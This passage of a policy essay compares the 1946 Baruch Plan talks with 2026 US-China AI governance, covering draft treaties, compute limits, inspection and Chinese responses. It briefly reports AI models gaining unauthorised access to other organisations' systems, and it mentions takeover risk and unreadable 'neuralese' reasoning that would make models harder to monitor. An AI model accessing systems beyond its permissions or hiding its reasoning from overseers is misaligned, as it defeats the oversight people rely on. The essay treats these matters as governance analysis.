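The follower might react before the lead becomes permanent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". The danger is greatest if China believes, as Anthropic does, that advantages in AI compound.

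Some recent evidence suggests that talks do not require a large lead. Before a US-China dialogue in September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing AI development. That month the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, when Chinese models were only months behind. But a hotline requires very little of either side, so it does not show that China would accept limits on training with the same gap between the two countries' models.

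The strategy also relies on the same lead for both safety work and bargaining. If American companies use up a 12-month lead on safety work while China continues, the United States will have no lead left to bargain with. Washington could keep the lead for negotiations, but then the companies could not use it for safety work first. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too or if export controls kept widening the gap.

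Lifland would negotiate first. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government looked for ways to hold China back.

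## AI treaty proposals and what each does to the leader's advantage

Other groups want the United States to negotiate limits on AI without widening its lead first. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends an American-Chinese deal called Plan A. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially any economically useful task more cheaply than people can. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi 2025) calls for a new kind of treaty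 conference.

The table classifies the four proposals. The last column is an inference from their terms and assumes that everyone complies.

| Proposal | Main limit | Who can block a decision | Kind of rule | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | No new training run above 10^24 operations | The United States or China | Common ceiling on paper, freeze in practice | Stays, but cannot grow |
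| Plan A | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together | Nobody formally | Common ceiling, with published research | Mostly disappears |
| Intelsat for AGI | Training above 10^27 operations only with the project's approval | The United States; its allies on major questions | Staged transfer to allies | Probably grows |
| Baruch Plan for AI | Left to an assembly | Left to an assembly | Undecided | Undecided |

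### MIRI's halt

MIRI's draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take, because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need permission, and smaller ones would not. Companies could retrain models that predate the agreement, but only up to 10^23 operations.

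Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared buildings that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so anyone cheating would need a much larger cluster to reach 10^24 sooner.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. MIRI cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do work that takes about 3,900 today. The draft therefore bans research that advances general AI. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and it would have governments check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

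The United States and China would make Executive Council decisions by consensus, and either could veto the technical staff. The halt has no end date, and MIRI expects it might last decades. Either government could therefore keep the other under the limit for as long as it liked.

Both countries would register their chips on the same schedule, so neither would have to go first. This avoids the hidden veto in the Baruch Plan. MIRI suggests building up to the full agreement through milder transparency measures. The register would also be a list of targets, as a survey of Soviet uranium would have been in 1946. MIRI considers this an advantage because it wants governments to be able to disable the chips of a country that breaks the agreement.

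MIRI's plan seems to give up less than MIRI acknowledges when it says the plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Companies could keep using the models they already had, including ones trained far above the limit, and nobody could legally train a new model to match them. An American company with a model trained on 10^26 operations would keep it, while its Chinese rival would be stuck with whatever it had when the treaty took effect. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a legal run could match that model after about four years, but the research ban is meant to prevent this. The United States would mainly give up the chance to extend its lead and to build superintelligence first.

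Third countries get much worse terms. Suppose a French company wanted to train a medium-sized model using 5 × 10^22 operations. It would have to show the treaty's technical staff all its code and data, then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. France would have no vote on the rules, though the Council could invite it to discussions or give it a seat later. A country that refused to join could not legally obtain AI chips. It would face sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt its work if it seemed to be building superintelligence.

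MIRI's proposed agreement would limit even countries that don't join because, MIRI argues, a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. India, by contrast, could stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build a bomb. MIRI expects most countries to join once they understand the danger, and suggests offering them security and access to AI infrastructure. The two leading powers would accept the same ban on new training as everyone else, but only they would decide when it should end. The five nuclear powers never accepted the treaty's ban on weapons for themselves.

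The draft's greatest weakness is that a country could break out of it quickly. MIRI concedes that this is because the chips would still exist, and that destroying them and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on inspection and the threat of enforcement to prevent cheating. That threat is believable against a small country but less so between the United States and China, since either would have to attack the other's data centres.

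### Plan A and the case for letting others catch up

The AI Futures Project wants AI development to continue slowly and in public while the rest of the world catches up. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure, then pause all new training, negotiate, and resume under joint rules. The pause lasts about six months.

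Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments then raise a capability ceiling at the same time and rate. Its author, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the plan's text. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop again when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment. Under the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040, though they could wait longer if alignment remained unsolved.

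Each country would regulate its own companies and let the other's auditors into its data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports the planners' estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose within that time. Other countries would be observers with little or no vote, and in return they would get access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

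Companies would also have to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments. Only the trained models, some of the data and a few other details would stay secret. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, argues that this would make the deal more stable by removing much of the reward for racing. It gives the example of "neuralese", a way for AI to reason that people cannot read. Many researchers would prefer that nobody developed it, but each company has a reason to try in case a rival develops it first. If every discovery became public immediately, a company that developed neuralese would make its models harder to monitor and gain no advantage over its competitors.

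Publication would also let thousands of outsiders look for violations, who would be harder to evade than a small team of auditors. With many companies in many countries at the frontier, no single government or chief executive would control all the best AI.

If China thinks it is losing, its reason to sign is simple. Astral Codex Ten says "an enforced tie would be in their favor". America's reason is less obvious. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI threatens the country that owns it in ways that nuclear weapons do not, because it might turn on its makers or help a president or a company seize control of the country. A government that believed this would think the advantage it was giving up could threaten its own survival.

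The deal would still be a big sacrifice for the United States. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's AI compute would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent. The American advantage over China would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one, and the published algorithms would remove most of the remaining advantage.

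Plan A tries to make part of this reversible through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put almost all of its own in Canada, so that each could quickly destroy the other's. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep working. Both countries would store some chips out of the rival's reach, in the same ratio between them as before the deal. If the deal collapsed and each side destroyed or disabled the chips within its reach, the ten-to-one American advantage in compute would return.

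That reset reassures the United States but weakens China's threat. If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres, but it then loses its own and falls from about half the American level of compute to a tenth. Forethought thinks a government in this position might well hesitate, and a delay of a few days could be fatal. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

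Forethought also worries about how fast any new race would be. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. At that rate, an acceleration that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

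Kokotajlo and his colleagues knew about this problem, which is why they made the data centres so vulnerable. But the threat works only while both governments believe that a runaway acceleration would be worse than losing the data centres, and a future president may not believe that. Forethought would start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, which leaves less hardware for a cheat to exploit. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and models that gain ability from more compute are probably easier to make safe than models that gain it from better software. Forethought still thinks that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

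Other critics fear that somebody would use the threat too readily. Friedman points out that vulnerable data centres invite sabotage or a first strike during a false alarm, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both are sovereign countries with their own interests. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China might trigger the destruction deliberately if its economy relied less on AI chips than America's did. In response to the criticism that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes, a co-author replied that bargaining case by case under open research would still be better than the current race, and invited improvements.

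The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance. It expects the leading American companies and much of the executive branch to oppose publishing research. In *total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, expects a narrower system based on outside auditors, because full publication would reduce the United States' lead so much.

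But a narrower system might not protect much of that lead. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication. If researchers worked inside a guarded site but could go home, 47 percent would still leak, because people remember algorithms. Reducing this to 14 percent would require keeping the researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communications, which few of them would accept.

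### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that allies will accept American control of a joint project if they get a say in important decisions and a promise to renegotiate later. Forethought's 2026 proposal turns this into a draft treaty with tentative terms. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member. Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make it easier for China to join.

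Members would agree not to train models using more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but hopes it would put the project far enough ahead to pause at dangerous moments without losing its lead.

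The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other founders would share 15 percent, and all countries in good standing would share 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

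The allies' influence depends heavily on that second condition, but Forethought's draft treaty text omits it. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make even major decisions alone. With the condition, it would need support from five of the other eight founders. Either way, it could block any major decision, including a change to the treaty.

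Nonmember countries would be in good standing if they stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. They would get access to some of the project's models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the profits. Members and nonmembers in good standing would share 10 percent of the profits, half divided equally among countries and half by population. China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9 percent of the profits. Members would exclude nonmembers that are not in good standing from AI-related trade.

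This plan is a staged transfer, but only to US allies. They would get part-ownership, technology and some votes immediately, and might get better terms later. The United States would probably gain relative to China, since its allies would add their money, talent and control of chipmaking equipment. Forethought says the plan lets the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". It also calls the choice of founding members unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks a broader group may not be feasible.

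The most serious problem is that renegotiation could come as late as five years after the project develops AGI, or 2045 if that comes first. In the 1964 satellite talks, all sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could expect to renegotiate from a stronger position. Five years after AGI, the project might already have superintelligence, and the allies might have little left to bargain with. Forethought noted in 2025 that the United States might be less willing to trade away its later influence if its dominance was growing.

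Forethought proposes giving the allies physical safeguards. Half of the project's compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of an encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. The allies also have more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, because American companies depend on Dutch chipmaking machines. But that power is greatest before they sign, so they would do better to insist on a fixed date for renegotiating the agreement before AGI is developed.

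A reader of the forum version, *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, doubted that so many countries could keep the technology from spreading. A leak would let outsiders catch up, perhaps without the project's precautions.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, launched in December 2024, wants a treaty on the scale of the 1946 plan, with a global federal organisation to manage AI's dangers and share its benefits. Guerreschi, who coordinates the Coalition, would mainly change how countries write the treaty. He argues that ordinary negotiations would be too slow and that other countries would refuse strict bans that the United States and China had drafted without them. He proposes an assembly with a deadline, modelled on the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787. The United States, China and other powerful countries would have extra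 weight in the assembly and a larger share of the benefits.

Guerreschi's criticism of a two-country treaty applies directly to MIRI's Executive Council. A French or Indian government would have more reason to accept inspectors under rules it had helped to write. He is less convincing when he says that nobody could judge the progress of such talks until there was a finished treaty, as happened with the Baruch Plan in 1946. Baruch and Gromyko presented their terms in public within five days of each other, and their disagreement over who should disarm first was obvious from the start. The delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention, by contrast, met in secret.

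Guerreschi's launch statement sets no training limit, inspection system or order of steps, so its effect on the American lead would depend on what the assembly decided. An assembly could still deadlock over the questions on which the Baruch Plan failed. It might also outvote the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that on a matter of national survival. Giving them extra votes would reduce this risk but would also give other countries less say.

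### The American case against signing

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that other countries would use any limit on American AI to catch up or race ahead. They expect authoritarian governments to cheat. They also think AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, which need scarce or bulky components. Verifying an AI treaty would require access to models, data and code, and they doubt that governments and companies would allow this because the technology is so valuable. They support dialogue on safety but not binding constraints.

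McBride and Thierer's warning about catching up applies to some treaties much more than others. Plan A is meant to let China catch up. Under MIRI's halt, China could catch up only by cheating or if the research ban failed, and Forethought's project would probably leave China further behind. They also object that countries cannot agree on what makes an AI safe or fair. That is a problem for treaties about the values of AI systems, but governments can count chips without agreeing on values.

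Their argument about access is stronger. MIRI's draft would have Chinese inspectors check the code of American training runs above 10^22 operations. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they read. MIRI admits that verification might leak sensitive information but considers the risk worth taking.

McBride and Thierer also say that the cost of training advanced AI is changing rapidly, which would make a treaty harder to enforce. MIRI agrees that enforcement will get harder and concludes that governments should sign soon and restrict research. The two sides disagree most about the value of a lead. McBride and Thierer expect it to bring the leading country security and wealth, while MIRI expects that whoever builds superintelligence with today's methods will lose control of it, so a lead would protect nobody.

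### Who keeps the know-how?

If MIRI's halt collapsed after a few years, the United States would probably restart first, because it would still have the most chips and the engineers who trained the largest models. After several decades, many of those engineers would have retired, and the advantage they gave the country would be much smaller. In Forethought's project, the company that built the models would have the most experience, and it would probably be American. Its staff would keep that experience even if the kill switches shut down its data centres.

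Plan A reverses the order of 1946, when American planners wanted to disclose bomb design last. Companies would publish their methods early, and the hardware would be under threat of destruction. Forethought points out that if the agreement collapsed, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute but would keep the published algorithms and most likely the latest chip technology. The United States could not take these back.

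Publication could also endanger the treaty. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware that inspectors could never find. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The first commenter wanted governments to restrict publication, and the United States and China to station officials in each other's laboratories. A third participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such algorithm, and each could secretly run it.

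## China's objection to an American-led slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked American AI companies to slow down and China to cooperate with them, while Washington continued to deny China advanced chips. Chinese critics called this a way to preserve American dominance, and Molotov had made a similar charge against the Baruch Plan in 1946. Unlike Baruch, who spoke for the American government, Amodei spoke for a company, and President Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown the next day.

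### The replies of 13 to 16 September

The first and harshest reply came on 13 September from the *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. It ran an editorial that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial said that Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI, protect an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. It also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

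The Foreign Ministry gave a milder response when reporters asked about the essay on 14 September. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. He criticised the tone of the American debate but neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

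It is less clear what the Commerce Ministry was answering. Stan reports that it called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". The Associated Press story on ABC News links a similar complaint to an accusation by the FBI and two other American agencies, made a few days before the essay, that Chinese developers were engaged in "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted to monopolize the industry. The ministry may have made both remarks, or the two reports may have linked a single remark to different events.

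The *Global Times* then published interviews with Chinese experts, including *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) and *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Stan summarises a third interview.

| Expert | Position | Argument | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin Qiang | Center for American Studies, Fudan University | Governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold other countries back | Chen |
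| Xiao Qian | Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models | Stan |
| Xiang Ligang | Technology policy commentator | Amodei wants China's cooperation and also wants to slow China down | Stan |
| Zhou Mi | Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation | Americans expect any country that overtakes them to push them down | Qi |
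| Li Yong | China Association of International Trade | Runaway AI is a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments have not put them far ahead | Qi |
| Ma Jihua | Telecoms analyst | Companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep running | Qi |

These people were speaking for themselves, but a state newspaper chose whom to quote, so the interviews are better evidence of which arguments it wanted to publish than of what Chinese researchers generally think.

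### Do both American camps want to keep the lead?

Ma and Li made the broadest claim, that both the executives who wanted a slowdown and the officials who opposed one wanted to preserve American dominance. The officials hardly disputed this. Trump said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they built but also to stay ahead of China.

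Amodei was just as open about wanting to keep the lead, since he would let democracies slow down only by as much as they were ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed his call for a slower pace. The experts were therefore right that both camps want to keep the lead, and they could have quoted the Americans to show it.

The warnings of danger are not necessarily a pretext. Amodei asked for limits on his own company as well as tighter chip controls, while an executive who cared only about the lead could have asked for the chip controls alone. Ma predicted that no company would slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paused some of their training, so the prediction was wrong, though not by much if forecasters are right that Anthropic's delay will matter little.

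Zhou's remark is harder to answer. He was describing the security dilemma. American officials assume that China would use a lead to dominate them, so they try to keep China behind, and Chinese officials then conclude that American safety proposals are really attempts to do the same. But Chinese suspicion can also create American distrust, since an American who reads a Chinese claim that the slowdown is a plot may conclude that China has no interest in safety.

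Speaking to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to compute. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles while the United States and its allies were still restricting technology sales to the Soviet bloc, so an embargo does not rule out an arms agreement. But the Soviet Union had already built its missiles, and the embargo did not stop it from keeping them. Chip controls, by contrast, restrict the main input to the technology that an AI agreement would limit, so China would be promising restraint while the United States was already trying to slow it down.

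### Chinese fears and Chinese proposals

Chinese leaders have expressed their own worries about AI. According to the Associated Press, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Xi Jinping raised the subject at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them.

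China's main international proposal is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to obstruct other countries' development. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. Chen reports that when the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the Chinese ambassador Jia Guide presented the initiative as a way to help countries share the benefits of AI.

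Both proposals are mostly about access to technology, which a follower lacks, and neither would cap anyone's training runs. If American companies shared more technology and Washington dropped its chip controls, the American lead would shrink, so China's programme suits China about as well as Amodei's suits the United States. China's programme also appeals to the many countries that are further behind and have no prospect of building a leading model themselves. Chinese companies already let anyone download models that Qi, citing the bank JPMorgan, places close to the American frontier. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with this open-source AI.

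In early October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a more specific agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people involved in the Chinese side of the talks. It suggested that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as seriously out of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. It also suggested that they hear from more countries during the talks.

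Binding rules on reporting would probably burden the United States more at first. American companies had already disclosed several incidents. On 9 September, for example, Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems on four occasions. The other government learns something from such a report about what the newest models can do, and the country with the stronger models would have more to reveal. That may be one reason the country that is behind would like such a rule, though the rule would also be useful to anyone who feared an escaped model.

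### The Washington summit and what followed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside their trade talks on the weekend before the summit (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Roytburg calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That weekend, Bessent pressed for a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents.

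Trump and Xi agreed to create the channel and to hold regular talks, which the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for machines far beyond human ability. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had adopted the term. The Chinese government called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The Americans expected the next session by November, and the Chinese in November.

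Neither promise limits what anyone may build, so neither directly affects the American lead. The terms were also vague. Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw some value in the modest steps. He told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make stability last longer than the leaders' personal diplomacy would, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

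On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen later that month. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The new rules also covered foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, the gap that Congress had been slow to close.

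Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed on the need for minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the new commitment would work.

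It is unclear whether officials also held the separate session promised for November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still carried a note on 24 November that the next dialogue was set for that month, which suggests that the leaders' meeting did not count as the session. Abiri wanted the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

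A promise about military decisions was probably easy to make because it doesn't weaken either country's position in the race. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

### How AI in 2026 differs from the bomb in 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the atomic negotiations partly for possible lessons about AI. Their paper came out in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and the United States banned sales of its best AI chips to China. Both events have changed the comparison between the two technologies.

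The biggest change since 1946 is the size of the American lead. The Soviet Union had no bomb then, while Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones. If talks with Washington broke down, China would still have capable models and companies that know how to train the next ones. It therefore has less to fear from a stalled agreement than Stalin did, and less reason to accept poor terms.

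However, the American lead in chips is much longer. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". This may explain why Chinese critics objected much more to the chip controls than to the slowdown. A general slowdown with free trade in chips would give China time to catch up, whereas chip controls alone would keep it behind in the most important input.

Private companies are also far more important than they were in 1946. The Manhattan Project used private contractors, but the government owned the bombs and the plants, so Truman could have offered to give them up. Today American companies own the leading models and compete with one another and with China. To make a promise to Beijing, a president would have to bind these companies by law or bargain with each of them, and Johnson said in September that the companies could regulate themselves. Chinese officials also have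 to guess whether an executive's essay is a business plan or a preview of American policy. Stan mocks the Commerce Ministry for confusing the two, but the confusion was understandable, because Amodei was asking Washington for the kind of controls it already had and later tightened.

AI is easier to inspect than atomic energy in some ways. Inspectors don't have to search for hidden ore, and according to Plan A, the American and Chinese governments could find nearly all existing chips. But AI is harder to inspect in other ways, because a trained model, unlike a reactor, can be copied onto a disk, and research on algorithms leaves little for an inspector to see.

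The pattern of secrecy has partly reversed as well. Stalin hid his atomic programme, whereas anyone can download and test several of the best Chinese models. American companies keep their strongest models to themselves. China's openness would help a little with verification, since American researchers can measure the progress of these models without asking permission. They can learn much less about how the companies trained them, or about models that have not been released. An agreement also could not recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

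Atomic energy had almost no commercial value in 1946. The power stations promised in the March report did not yet exist, so nobody lost sales by waiting for them. AI already brings in large revenues, which makes restraint more expensive for both countries and gives each a reason to suspect the other's motives, as Xiao suspected Anthropic's. AI's commercial value also gives the United States a way to bargain. It could let China buy better chips in return for limits on training, an exchange with no close equivalent in the atomic talks.

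That offer may be losing its value. Washington already lets China buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under licence, but Bessent says there have been few orders because Chinese companies are trying to build their own supply. If so, the United States would do better to make the trade soon, although China might refuse in order to protect its chipmakers.

The deepest difference may be whether extra capability eventually stops mattering. Extra nuclear capability largely did. The United States was far ahead when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, but once each country could devastate the other, a few thousand more warheads changed little. A country that built its arsenal years after the leader could still get most of what it wanted.

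Nobody knows whether AI will be like this. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a country seven months ahead has models 1.5 times as capable as its rival's. If AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every two months, the same lead makes its models about 11 times as capable. The follower would then fall further behind each month even if it stayed seven months behind, and might never get another chance to catch up. Trump assumed something like the second case when he spoke of winning AI. If he is right, a leader would be very reluctant to stop and a follower could not safely accept a freeze, which would make agreement harder than in 1946. If capability levels off instead, China could accept a temporary disadvantage, because it would eventually get close enough.

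### Where the Soviet and Chinese objections match

The table compares the Soviet position between 1946 and 1948 with the Chinese one in 2026. The Chinese column draws on state media as well as official statements.

| Question | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What is the American aim? | To keep a monopoly of the bomb | To keep "technological hegemony" |
| Does the leader practise restraint? | No, it makes more bombs while it negotiates | No, its companies want others to slow down first |
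| What is the main grievance? | The American bombs | The chip controls |
| What should happen first? | Destroy all bombs, then discuss control | Talk, agree on definitions and report incidents |
| Who should decide? | The Security Council, with a veto | A wider group of countries, through the UN |

The first two rows contain nearly the same complaint. Each follower correctly observed that the leading power was improving its position while talking about shared danger. American arsenals grew throughout the atomic talks, and American officials tightened the chip controls three days before Shenzhen. Molotov could have used some of the Chinese wording almost unchanged, such as Xin's warning about locking in existing advantages.

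The Soviet and Chinese positions differ most over what to do next. Gromyko's draft treaty would have stripped the United States of its bombs within three months. China has asked for nothing so drastic, partly because the United States has not proposed a control treaty. The Soviet Union long resisted inspection, but the subject hardly came up in the September exchange. Amodei wanted verification, but his Chinese critics focused on chips and motives. If the United States did propose inspectors for Chinese data centres, China might well object as strongly as the Soviet Union did, so its relative silence on inspection so far is weak evidence that it would accept verification.

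In 1946 the United States led in nuclear technology and pressed for strict international control, which the Soviet Union resisted. The United States was again the leader in September 2026, but its government was reluctant when Xi asked for safeguards at the White House. Xi's request may have been sincere, but it also carried little risk for China, because he could expect Trump to refuse anything that slowed American companies.

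The last row shows almost the reverse of 1946. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto because it expected to be outvoted. China also has a veto in the Security Council, but it wants to bring more countries into the discussion, many of which would like cheap models and resent restrictions on chips. In both periods, the government that expected to win a vote favoured giving the majority a larger say.

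## Is it justified to preserve a lead?

A leading power gains from staying ahead, but that does not make its reasons wrong. The United States had grounds for keeping its bombs in 1946 while Stalin was building his own, and American AI companies have grounds for worrying about what the Chinese government would do with the strongest models. For AI, the case for preserving a lead rests on four claims:

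1. Somebody will hold a large advantage during the transition to superintelligence.
2. The present leader would use that advantage better than its rivals would.
3. The leader can stay ahead until the danger has passed.
4. Everyone else will benefit too.

All four have to be true for the case to hold up. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the case would have a 41 percent chance of holding up.

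### Will somebody hold the advantage?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a possible future in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how this might happen. Once AI can do AI research, progress might speed up so much that superintelligent AI soon makes up more than 99 percent of the economy. The people running the project would choose whom the AI obeys, and therefore whether to share power with anyone else.

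Forethought also lists a less dramatic possibility, in which bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up. Nobody would then hold a decisive advantage, and a government that had taken risks to get one would have gained little. Supporters of preserving a lead can reply that a government should plan for the worse case, since it might never recover from losing to a rival with superintelligence.

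Even if one body ends up in charge, it need not be a country. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and that one set up before anyone had a decisive lead might share the benefits more fairly. If somebody is going to hold the advantage, governments have good reason to settle in advance who, and the current leader is only one candidate.

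### Would the leader use it better?

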